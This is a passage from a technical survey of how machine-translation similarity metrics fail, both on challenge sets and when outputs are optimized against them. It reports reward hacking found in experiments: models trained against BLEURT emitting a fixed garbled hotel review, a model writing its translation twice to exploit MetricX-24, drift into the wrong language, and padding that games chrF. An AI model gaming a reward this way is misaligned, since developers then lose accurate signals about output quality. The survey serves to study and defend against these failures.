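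When the researchers read the results, they noticed that selection with COMET often produced wrong numbers and names, even when most of the samples had them right. In one case, the source gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the selected translation gave 1980. They then used a script to find mismatched numbers in the selected translations and checked each mismatch by hand.

| Metric used for selection | Numbers with a genuine error |
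|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessments (wmt20-comet-da) | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM scores (wmt21-comet-mqm) | 16.6% |

Jinnai and colleagues used wmt20-comet-da in their translation experiments, so their proximity term may have had the same weakness.

BLEU did better here than the dosage example would suggest. Sampled translations all differ somewhat in wording, so BLEU penalizes each candidate by a similar amount for wording, and the choice can then depend on which candidate has the same number as most of the samples. In the dosage example, the choice was between a near-copy with an error and a complete rewording.

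Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by editing human translations and recording how much each edit lowered the MBR value under wmt20-comet-da. The average drop was 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. Substituting another human translation of the same sentence moved the value by 0.111 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. This suggests a penalty ratio of about one third for numbers (0.037/0.111), although the substitution isn't strictly a harmless paraphrase, since one translation may be better than the other.

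When the researchers edited machine translations and compared them with two human translations instead of the samples, the drops grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360 but stayed in roughly the same proportions, so the poor quality of some samples doesn't explain the result.

In an earlier test, the 2021 WMT metrics task organizers swapped numbers in good translations and found that COMET mostly preferred the correct versions. The test missed the problem because it couldn't show that other differences between translations, including harmless ones, changed the score more than a wrong number did.

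### ACES, DEMETR and SMAUG

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a public collection of 36,476 translation examples covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Each example pairs a good translation with an incorrect one, and a metric succeeds if it scores the good one higher.

Some of these examples have the same form as the penalty ratio test. One human translation reads "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". The incorrect version copies it but replaces Madonna with Garza, while the good version rewords the whole sentence and keeps the names. A metric that only compares each version with the human translation succeeds exactly when its penalty ratio is above 1.

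An ACES score is the number of successes minus the number of failures, divided by the number of examples, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows these scores as success rates, with ties counted as failures. COMET-22 here is the 2022 competition entry, which combined two models. MetricX is the largest 2022 version trained on MQM scores.

| Metric | Omitted content | Wrong numbers, names, dates and other invented details | Real-world knowledge, including antonyms | Wrong but related language |
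|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72% | 29% | 12% | 83% |
| chrF | 89% | 43% | 35% | 85% |
| BERTScore | 88% | 47% | 52% | 78% |
| BLEURT | 91% | 57% | 70% | 77% |
| COMET-20 | 90% | 51% | 63% | 52% |
| COMET-22 | 90% | 73% | 79% | 34% |
| MetricX | 77% | 86% | 86% | 34% |

The surface-overlap metrics did worst on changes of detail and best on changes of language. COMET-22 and MetricX showed the opposite pattern. For example, they often scored a Catalan translation higher than a Spanish one when the target language was Spanish. This may be because their multilingual encoders place translations close together, or because the Catalan text was a human translation and the Spanish one a machine translation. Even so, a developer who switched from chrF to COMET-22 to protect numbers could lose some protection against a change of language.

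Wording still affected the metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. On a set of real translation errors, their success rate was 11 percentage points lower when the good version used a synonym for the reference's word than when it used the same word. When the incorrect version rearranged the reference's words, for example by swapping Oslo and Zurich, they succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

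*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) set an easier test with 35 kinds of edit. A metric only had to score a machine translation into English above a damaged copy of it, with no paraphrase to score. The table shows how often each metric did so.

| Metric | Antonym | Negation | Replaced name | All critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 65.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| chrF | 83.8% | 90.8% | 98.7% | 91.1% |
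| BERTScore | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| COMET | 97.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| BLEURT | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.8% |

BLEU's low rate on antonyms is partly due to ties, which count as failures. If the machine translation used a word that was not in the human translation, replacing that word with its opposite may not change the overlap.

The near-perfect rates for the other metrics are weak evidence of protection, because even a tiny drop in score counts as a success. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the size of each drop relative to the drop from an empty translation. For BERTScore, the average was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence. If the developer counts lowercasing as harmless, the penalty ratio is about 0.13. Scores from every neural metric they tested also fell more for a word repeated four times than for a wrong number.

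SMAUG automatically damages sentences, targeting named entities, numbers, meaning and content (*Do Not Change Me*, 2025). *xCOMET* (2023) used it to test a newer metric from the COMET family that also marks the errors it detects. Negation errors, wrong numbers and wrong names lowered the median score by around 20 points, so learned metrics can become much more sensitive to these details. But this test had no paraphrases either, so it doesn't show whether the penalty ratio is above 1.

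*ACES* (2023), which followed up on the original a year later, found that even metrics with better overall scores had not improved consistently across the main kinds of error.

### WMT challenge sets in 2025 and 2026

Most of the metrics in these tables now have successors, and the WMT challenge sets are the main public test of these newer metrics. According to WMT (2025), metric developers score each research team's examples, and the team then analyses the scores. Four teams took part in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues summarize their findings.

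CoDrift contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. The set targets metrics that score a translation without a comparison text, but a similar weakness would be serious in a proximity penalty, because a policy could keep the opening of a typical answer and add almost anything after it.

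GAMBIT+ tests whether metrics react to a change that should not matter. Its source texts mention an occupation without specifying gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that should receive nearly the same score. The difference in scores was statistically significant for every metric in the analysis. The average normalized gap was over 100% for UvA-MT, which is built on a language model, and below 4% for several others. In a proximity penalty, such a gap would push the policy towards one gender.

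MSLC25 found that some metrics gave unexpected scores to empty texts. On SSA-MTE, which covers 11 language pairs from sub-Saharan Africa, most metrics had a correlation with human ratings below 0.4. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained submission, so a developer working in these languages has little reason to assume a learned metric will be better.

None of the four sets pairs a wrong number or a dropped negation with a harmless paraphrase, so they don't provide penalty ratios for current metrics. For 2026, WMT also invited challenge sets for a new task, in which a system must decide whether a translation is free of errors. These sets could include harmless rewordings, because marking one as an error would count against the system. WMT ranks LLM judges on ordinary translations, so a developer who wants to use one as a similarity metric still has to test it on edits.

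### Repairing a metric that fails

The cheapest repair is an exact check. Software extracts certain details from both texts, such as numbers, and adds a fixed cost λ if they differ:

cost(y, y′) = 1 − U(y, y′) + λ · [numbers differ]

The bracket is 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match. In the tenfold-dose example, any λ above 0.667 gives the wrong dose a larger penalty than the paraphrase.

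Such a check needs almost no computing time, but it penalizes harmless changes of format. The script that Amrhein and Sennrich used wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for example when "3 pm" became "15:00" or "15" became "fifteen". A correct conversion from feet to metres would also fail. Names are harder to check than numbers. When the researchers used software to find people's names in two human translations of the same sentences, the names matched with an F1 of only 74% to 78%, so a strict check would penalize many good outputs.

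Adding exact checks cannot correct how the metric scores the dropped "Do not". A number check makes no difference because all three texts contain the number 50. A check for the word "not" raises both penalties by λ, because the paraphrase lacks the word too. The ratio (0.125 + λ) / (0.778 + λ) approaches 1 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the edit that drops "Do not" is still penalized less than the paraphrase.

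An entailment model is better suited to this edit. It takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *MENLI* (2022) proposes evaluation metrics based on such models. A good entailment model should predict that "Take more than 50 mg a day" contradicts the original, and that the paraphrase and the original follow from each other.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the model has to run on every pair of outputs in both directions. The developer must also decide what counts as a difference. If each text has to follow from the other, the metric penalizes any added or omitted detail, even a useful one. In an example from ACES, "A man died" follows from "A man was murdered", but the reverse isn't true. Penalizing only contradictions would allow useful additions, but it would also allow harmful ones that contradict nothing.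 On open-ended questions, there are often two good answers where neither entails the other, so a metric that requires entailment in both directions would treat nearly every pair as completely different.

A developer can also combine metrics, as Amrhein and colleagues recommend. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) combines surface-overlap metrics with neural ones. However, the penalty ratio of a weighted average of two costs always lies between the ratios of the two metrics, and taking the larger cost for each text cannot produce a ratio above the better of the two. Either combination can therefore pass on an edit only if at least one of the metrics already does.

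Suppose an entailment-based metric gives the dropped negation a penalty of 0.9 and the paraphrase a penalty of 0.1 (values assumed for illustration). Averaging these equally with word overlap gives penalties of 0.51 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.17. The combination passes as long as word overlap has less than about 55% of the weight. The equal average keeps some of word overlap's protection of format and language, but it penalizes the harmless paraphrase more than four times as heavily as entailment alone does. Running both metrics also takes more computation.

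Amrhein and Sennrich tried to make COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers and names by retraining it. They took translations containing numbers or names, damaged one detail in each, and lowered the translation's human rating by a fixed amount. They added about 61,000 of these examples to COMET's 640,000 original training examples. The retrained metric agreed with human ratings about as well as before, and using it to select translations produced fewer mismatched numbers.

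COMET retrained on synthetic data still did worse than BLEU in both directions. The F1 between numbers in the source and in the selected translation was 92.7% into English, compared with 93.9% for BLEU, and 90.2% into German, compared with 91.4%. Adding more synthetic data did not help. The researchers suspect that COMET's pretrained encoder represents different numbers so similarly that later training cannot easily separate them.

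Retraining also requires thousands of edited examples, computing time and a new check against human ratings. Every synthetic edit in this experiment was harmful, so a metric trained this way might learn to penalize any change to a number, even rewriting "15" as "fifteen". Adding examples with harmless format changes and their original ratings might prevent that.

After any repair, the developer should repeat the whole test on new outputs and include harmless changes that the repair might block. A good result on the examples that inspired the repair is not enough. Frias's rule combining cosine with word overlap, for example, did little better than chance on new texts.

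### Blind spots that nobody thought to test

Edited outputs can only reveal weaknesses someone thought to test for. DEMETR consists of single sentences, so it contains no errors that depend on the surrounding text, and ACES concentrates on accuracy. Neither collection tests whether a metric detects when a refusal becomes compliance or an answer becomes rude. Developers who care about these changes have to write their own examples.

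Selecting outputs with the metric alone, as Amrhein and Sennrich did, takes less foresight because the mistakes come from the model. A developer can run the selection with two different metrics and read the outputs where they disagree. Besides the wrong numbers and names, the researchers found reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words that they had not set out to test.

This method depends on a reader recognizing the mistakes. If both metrics share a weakness, they may select the same bad output, and the reader will see no disagreement. The samples also contain only the kinds of mistake that the reference policy already makes. Training can produce outputs that the reference policy would almost never generate, and this method doesn't test the metric on those.

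## How metrics behave when outputs are optimized against them

Researchers usually test a metric on outputs that nobody chose for their score on that metric. Optimization, however, compares many possible outputs and keeps those with the highest combined score, so even very rare errors in the metric can determine which outputs it keeps.

### Why rare errors matter under optimization

Suppose a metric greatly overrates one in every 10,000 outputs. A test on 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of including none of the overrated ones, so the metric will probably look accurate. A search through 50,000 outputs has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the search tends to keep it because its score is too high.

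When a similarity metric is used in a proximity term, an output that the metric overrates also needs a good proxy reward to be favored. Optimization only needs changes that raise the reward while similarity stays high, even if similarity doesn't increase, and a blind spot in the metric allows such changes.

Most published experiments maximize the similarity metric by itself rather than using it as a penalty. They mainly find outputs that score higher than they deserve, so their results apply only partly to penalties.

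### Selecting outputs with a single metric

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected the one with the highest MBR value under a given metric. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. The table gives average scores against human translations for 14 language pairs. MetricX scores are predicted errors, so lower is better.

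| Metric used for selection | MetricX | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 | 21.0 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 27.1 |

On every metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best. Selecting with MetricX cut the predicted error by more than half, but BLEU fell by almost a third.

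Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single learned metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and the Chinese–English translations selected with MetricX were significantly worse. On Chinese–English user reviews, selecting with MetricX lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the average penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

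In one example, a seller says an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. In the translation selected with MetricX, the seller says the item is not in stock. The rater deducted ten points for accuracy, but MetricX predicted a smaller error for this translation (0.26) than for the greedy one (0.66). MetricX compared each candidate only with the other samples and did not use the source text, so Kovacs and colleagues suspect that it gives better scores to fluent mistakes that many samples share.

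Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that newer models already write fluently, which leaves less for selection to improve. Only one person rated each translation, so the human scores are also somewhat noisy.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for the general problem of using the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Selecting from 20 English–Chinese candidates with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. A COMET-22 gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. The two metrics still moved in the same direction for about 63% of the texts, so most of the conflict came from the rest.

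Selecting outputs with an LLM judge can also raise its ratings while lowering another metric's scores. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, to select Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

This has affected public rankings. In the 2024 WMT translation task, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET for selection first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that re-rank candidates with metrics, and noted that some teams had optimized for the metrics used in the ranking. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system, with no preselection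 by automatic metrics.

### Harmless edits with a large penalty

A metric's score can also fall more than human ratings do after a small edit. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, started from 19,000 German–English translations and searched automatically for small edits that kept the text fluent but lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation. When one edit changed "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole", COMET fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 1.0.

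The experiment covered 36 combinations of metric, year and editing method. In 25 of them, the metric fell significantly more than the human ratings. The search kept only edits that caused a large drop in the metric, so some gap would appear even if the metric's errors were random. The experiment is better evidence that such edits are easy to find than that they are common. One editing method found a suitable edit for nearly every sentence under BERTScore and BLEURT, but for only about a fifth under COMET.

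In a proximity term, these edits lower the penalty ratio, because the metric charges too much for a nearly harmless change.

Huang and Baldwin also found cases where BERTScore gives inconsistent distances. In one, adding the word "good" to a translation moved it 0.27 standard deviations from the unedited version but increased its distance to the human translation by 0.40. The triangle inequality allows an increase of at most 0.27. The bound on the gap between two penalties therefore doesn't hold for BERTScore, and a small edit can change the penalty by more than the edit's measured distance suggests.

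### Training a model against a metric

Training can raise a metric's score much further than selection can. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned conventionally trained translation models to maximize one metric at a time. At each step, they generated 12 candidate translations of a source text, used the metric to score them against a human translation, and made the higher-scoring candidates more probable. The table shows the English–German results when the optimized metric peaked. BARTScore is based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given another.

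| Optimized metric | Steps to peak | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | 550 | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15% | −100% | −435% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative. With BLEURT as the objective, the model had mostly stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two almost identical versions of a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the staff. This review gets a BLEURT score of 0.87 when the comparison text is "123" and 0.90 when it is "a". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. With BARTScore as the objective, a German–English model learned to repeat "Mallorca!" many times.

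Hotel reviews are common in the translation model's training data, so the model could easily learn to write them. Yan and colleagues suspect that the same bias affected BLEURT, whose training data came from similar sources. The collapse happened when BLEURT guided translation from English into German or Chinese, but not in the three directions into English.

If BLEURT were the similarity metric in a proximity term, the hotel review would score as highly similar to every sample for every prompt. Suppose it scores 0.87 against all the samples and a normal output averages an assumed 0.75. The proximity term then gives the review an advantage of 0.12β, which grows with β.

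Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar failures with a newer metric and a larger model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model by reinforcement learning, with MetricX-24 as the reward and no human translations for comparison. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%, and the average output length fell to 40 tokens, compared with 62 for human translations. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, applied throughout training, did not prevent these failures, though a larger weight might have.

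A much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation twice, and it did so in every output. MetricX-24 can work with or without a comparison text and receives all its inputs joined into one string. Liu and colleagues believe that it therefore treated the second copy as a human translation that matched the first perfectly. Any similarity metric that joins two texts into a single input has the same risk, because an output could contain something that looks like the comparison text.

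This can also happen when the reward is not a public metric. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of a weaker model, which it did with 99.5% accuracy, and then used it to train the weaker model. The reward kept improving, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse, as the model began to add content that was not in the subtitles. The reward model had learned from the weaker model's original outputs, and its accuracy on those did not show how well it would score the new ones.

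### Exploits of surface-overlap metrics

In these experiments, BLEU and chrF look much safer than learned metrics. Choosing translations with chrF even slightly improved the COMET and BLEURT scores in the table of selection results. However, Pombal and colleagues found that selection with BLEU or chrF rarely improved any metric.

The training comparison is also not quite fair. Yan and colleagues chose their starting model for its BLEU score, and BLEU did not rise during fine-tuning. BERTScore peaked after 100 steps, whereas BLEURT was optimized for 5,750. BLEU's stability in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a long search.

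Arithmetic shows how a model could exploit chrF. Suppose an output contains a whole sample and then adds an equal amount of unrelated text. Recall R is 1 and precision P is about 0.5, so

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R) = 2.5 / 3 = 0.83

Doubling the length with any content lowers the score by only 0.17. The same addition lowers BLEU by about 0.5, because BLEU has no recall term that rewards keeping the original.

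Under chrF, such padding can even improve the MBR objective. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the answers have the same length and share no character sequences. Either answer alone has an average chrF of 0.5 across the samples, but an output that states one after the other scores 0.83 against every sample. With k such answers, stating them all scores 5/(4 + k) and stating one scores 1/k on average, so with five answers the scores are 0.56 and 0.20. Under BLEU, the two strategies score about the same. A model trained with a chrF penalty could therefore learn to list every common answer, even if they contradict each other.

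A text can get a high BLEU or chrF score against a sample only if it contains much of that sample's wording, so no fixed text can score well for every prompt. The main ways to exploit a surface-overlap penalty are therefore padding and small harmful edits to normal answers, such as a changed dose. A learned metric may also accept an output unrelated to the prompt, as BLEURT did with the hotel review.

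### When the metric is only part of the objective

MBR selection uses no reward. In a proximity term, the reward influences the choice too, so there is less pressure on the metric. If the reward and the similarity are independent and normally distributed among the candidates, the reduction is easy to calculate. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the reward and σ_U that of the MBR value. Compared with selection by the metric alone, selection by the sum exaggerates similarity by a fraction

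β · σ_U / √( σ_R² + β² · σ_U² )

If β · σ_U is a tenth of σ_R, the fraction is about 0.10, so selection overstates the chosen output's similarity by about a tenth as much. If the two are equal, the fraction is 0.71. A developer can measure both standard deviations on a pool of candidates to see which case applies.

This calculation is too optimistic when the reward model and the metric share errors. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained network agreed more closely with each other. This was true of BERTScore and BLEURT, which both use BERT, and of COMET and another metric, which both use XLM-RoBERTa. A reward model and a similarity metric built on the same network could likewise overrate the same output, and adding their scores would then double the error instead of diluting it.

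A small β also does not prevent harmful changes that raise the reward and barely affect the similarity. Optimization favors these changes because of the reward, and reducing β makes them easier to select. Experiments that maximize a metric alone provide little evidence about how often this happens.

Whether the metric uses a comparison text also matters. Liu and colleagues used MetricX without one, so part of their result may not apply to a proximity term, which compares each output with samples from the reference policy. If those samples are all in Spanish, a surface-overlap metric would heavily penalize a switch to Korean. A learned metric with a multilingual encoder might not, since such metrics do poorly on wrong-language challenge sets.

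### Selection stays within the reference policy's range

In best-of-N sampling, every candidate comes from the reference policy. However badly the reward and the metric behave, an output can win only if it is among the N samples, so

P(best-of-N returns y) ≤ N · π₀(y|x)

If the reference policy answers a medical question with a hotel review once in a million samples, best-of-N with 128 samples returns that review at most once in about 7,800 attempts. This bound, N · π₀, does not limit common mistakes. If one sample in 50 contains a wrong dose, the bound is above 1, and the outcome depends entirely on the reward and the penalty.

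Preference training on selected outputs is an intermediate case. A developer draws several outputs per prompt, uses the reward and the penalty to choose a better and a worse one, and trains the model to favour the better. The first round of training data stays within the reference policy's range, but the trained model may move outside it because it can exaggerate whatever the preferred outputs have in common. If the developer repeats the process with outputs drawn from the trained model, the candidates also move further from the reference policy.

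The evidence on training against a metric is fairly encouraging. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), uses a quality metric in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed that translations improved. Pombal and colleagues tested a milder influence, using a metric only to select the training data. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translations selected this way from a pool of 10 million. Most metrics scored the result higher than a model trained on a random selection, although each metric's scores favoured the model trained on the data it had been used to select. They also cite an earlier study that found inflated metric scores after preference training, so that risk remains.

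Reinforcement learning is not limited to a fixed range of outputs, because the model generates new ones at every step and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. An exploit that the reference policy almost never produces can therefore gradually become common. If each update made it 10% more probable, about 145 updates would multiply its probability by a million. But the model has to generate something close to the exploit before training can reinforce it, which may be why the hotel review took thousands of steps.

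Liu and colleagues provide a rare comparison of the two approaches using the same reward, which they had repaired after the failures described above. Fine-tuning on the best of 32 samples raised the average spBLEU score from 17.3 to 18.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 19.5. Training on selected outputs thus achieved about two thirds of the improvement without rewarding the outputs the model generated during training. They did not compare the two approaches using the original, faulty reward, which would have been a harder test.

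### Combining several metrics

An ensemble is harder to exploit because an output has to get undeservedly high scores on several metrics at once. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates under each metric in a group, then selected the one with the best average rank. In the human evaluation, the most successful group included learned metrics as well as BLEU and chrF, and its selections were significantly better than greedy decoding.

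Ensembles also helped in training. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the English–German outputs by their entropy, which reaches its maximum of 11.55 bits when all 3,003 texts are different. With BLEURT alone, the entropy fell to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common outputs. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT restored it to 11.55, so the repeated hotel reviews had gone, though entropy can't detect a flaw that appears in many differently worded outputs.

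Metrics that are combined should fail in different ways. Kocmi and colleagues point out that learned metrics often correlate strongly with one another, so averaging several of them only partly corrects their bias. For a proximity term, combining BLEURT with chrF would be more useful than combining it with another learned metric, because the hotel review shares little wording with a normal answer and chrF would therefore score it low.

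Components added to fix a reward can create new exploits. Liu and colleagues first added a check that the output was in the right language, which cut wrong-language outputs to 4%. But the translations, which had been too short, became too long, averaging 79 tokens against 62 for human translations. They then added an embedding-based score for how well the words of the source and the translation matched. Words copied from the source scored highest, which encouraged outputs that mixed the two languages, so they also had to detect and mask copied words. The final version of the reward brought the average length down to 65 tokens. In a blind English–Kannada comparison, people preferred the resulting translations to the original model's in 51% of cases and rated the two as equal in 39%.

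The weight of each component also needs tuning. As Liu and colleagues increased the weight of the word-matching score from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, but it fell to 16.7 at a weight of 25.

### Checking with a metric kept out of training

A common precaution is to evaluate the model with a metric that wasn't used to optimize it. This works poorly if the two metrics are similar. Kovacs and colleagues found that several learned metrics scored translations higher than those from greedy decoding even though people considered them worse. When Pombal and colleagues compared the COMET-optimized system from 2024 with its competitors, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828. MetricX, which had not been used for selection, was no more accurate, at 0.822.

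One attempt to correct the inflated scores used a model trained on unoptimized translations to predict COMET from other metrics. Accuracy stayed at 0.828 overall and rose only from 0.678 to 0.685 among the best systems.

A surface-overlap metric is a poor measure of quality (chrF scored 0.596 on the same test) but can help detect problems. When Liu and colleagues trained with MetricX and the language check, xCOMET improved from 69.5 to 73.0 on translation into seven languages, while spBLEU fell from 18.8 to 13.7. The fall in spBLEU pointed to a real problem, the excess length. Harmless paraphrasing could also have caused it, so a developer who sees two metrics conflict should read the outputs before deciding which one to trust.

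### Updating the metric during training

When their subtitle reward model failed, Li and colleagues began retraining it after each round on the translator's latest outputs, mixed with some older ones. GPT-4o's average rating of the translations rose from 3.13 for the original model to 3.68 in the second round, then fell to 3.53 in the third. The COMETKiwi score rose through all three rounds, so it did not reflect the decline. GPT-4o had also written the model's target translations, so its ratings partly measure resemblance to its own style.

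On a separate English–Chinese task, the reward model was trained to predict BLEU scores as well as preferences. Over the three rounds, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 when the reward included the predicted BLEU score, but fell from 33.3 to 30.1 with preferences alone. COMETKiwi also ended slightly higher when the predicted score was included.

Applying this to a proximity term requires labels for the new outputs. People could judge whether each output still reflects the reference policy's behavior, but repeating this every round is expensive. A developer could avoid paying for labels by training a model to tell the reference policy's outputs from the optimized policy's, but the penalty would then apply to any detectable difference, including the improvements the optimization was meant to produce.

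## Adding the metric to best-of-N selection and setting its weight

Best-of-N sampling demands less of a similarity metric than training does, because every candidate comes from the reference policy. Researchers have also used it to test similarity-based penalties on open-ended instructions, which are less like translation than any of the tasks in the metric tests so far.

### The MBR-BoN algorithm

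Jinnai and colleagues call their method MBR-BoN. For each prompt, it has six steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy.
2. Score each output with the proxy reward.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs.
4. Average each output's similarities to get its MBR value.
5. Multiply the MBR value by β and add it to the reward.
6. Return the output with the highest total.

The third step takes N² comparisons, but the measured time is small. On one modest GPU, Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate 128 outputs and 2 seconds to compute the similarities. This is at odds with the view of Yu, Wu and Block (2026), who in *From Curiosity to Caution* consider the step impractical even for moderate values of N.

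With sentence-embedding cosine, comparing each output with the pool's average vector gives the same MBR values as comparing every pair. The quadratic number of comparisons matters for metrics such as BLEURT or an entailment model, which run a neural network on every pair. For these, a developer can compare each candidate with only 16 of the samples, which cuts comparisons from 16,384 to 2,048 but makes the MBR values noisier.

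### Setting β

Jinnai and colleagues tuned β on a development set of 1,000 instructions for each dataset. They tried values from 0.000001 to 20 with N = 128 and kept the one whose selected outputs had the best gold reward. Trying another value takes almost no extra computation, because the rewards and similarities stay the same and only the sum changes.

The proxy rewards were three public reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between assistant answers. The table shows the selected values of β.

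| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The largest value is 400 times the smallest, so a developer can't copy β from someone else's experiment. β varies so much partly because it depends on the units of the reward. If one reward model's scores are spread forty times as widely as another's, it needs a β forty times as large for the same trade-off. Dividing the rewards and the MBR values by their standard deviations first would make β easier to compare across reward models and metrics. The value for OASST was the highest one tested, so the best value may be higher.

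The other main influence on the best β is how far the proxy reward can be trusted. SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a rank correlation of 0.66. When one served as the proxy and the other as the gold reward, the best β was close to zero and the penalty had little or no benefit. When OASST or another reward model, PairRM, was the gold reward for SHP-Large, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.20, and the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

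In a later analysis, tuning on 10 development instructions was enough to find a β close to the best one and to beat plain best-of-N. This makes it feasible to tune with human judges instead of a gold reward model, and the judges don't have to rate all 128 candidates. If a developer plots each candidate's reward against its MBR value, the method can only select candidates at the corners of the outer edge of the cloud of points, on the side where both values are high. There are usually only a handful of these candidates, and rating them is enough to compare every possible β.

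Ten instructions are enough for tuning average quality but far too few to reveal rare failures.

### Gains over plain best-of-N

Jinnai and colleagues ran their main experiments on two small language models from 2023, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Dolly. They drew up to 128 outputs per instruction and tested on 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 from each part of hh-rlhf. The gold reward was Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaFarm, its rank correlation was 0.32 with SHP-Large, 0.39 with SHP-XL and 0.40 with OASST, so all three were fairly poor proxies.

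In most settings, MBR-BoN had a higher average gold reward than both plain best-of-N and selection by the MBR value alone. Its proxy reward was lower than best-of-N's, as expected when a penalty reduces reward hacking.

A second experiment trained the proxy on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons to vary its quality. With few comparisons, the gold reward of plain best-of-N started to fall once N exceeded 32. MBR-BoN helped most when N was large and the proxy was poor. When the proxy was trained on 4,000 comparisons labelled by the same source as the gold model's, MBR-BoN did about as well as plain best-of-N.

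Jinnai and colleagues also used MBR-BoN to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred output was the one MBR-BoN selected from 128 samples, and the rejected output was the one with the lowest OASST reward. They built a comparison set using plain best-of-N to choose the preferred output. Models trained on the MBR-BoN pairs had higher average Eurus scores over three runs, and GPT-4o also rated them higher.

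No people rated the outputs in any of these experiments. The results show that the penalty can improve average quality as scored by other models, but nobody measured which behaviours it preserved.

### Two kinds of closeness

The direct evidence that the MBR objective measures proximity is that it correlates negatively with distance from the centre of the pool. On AlpacaFarm, Jinnai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 with ten dimensions, −0.75 with five and −0.57 with two. The correlation for log probability stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

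Since the distances and the similarities came from the same embedding model, the result shows only that closeness in an embedding differs from closeness in probability, so a developer can't substitute one for the other. It doesn't show which of them protects behaviour. If the embedding places an answer with a tenfold dose next to the correct answer, both are close to the centre by this measure too.

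A fairer test would use a distance that neither method computes, such as the share of samples that a reader judges to give the same advice.

### Win rates against best-of-N

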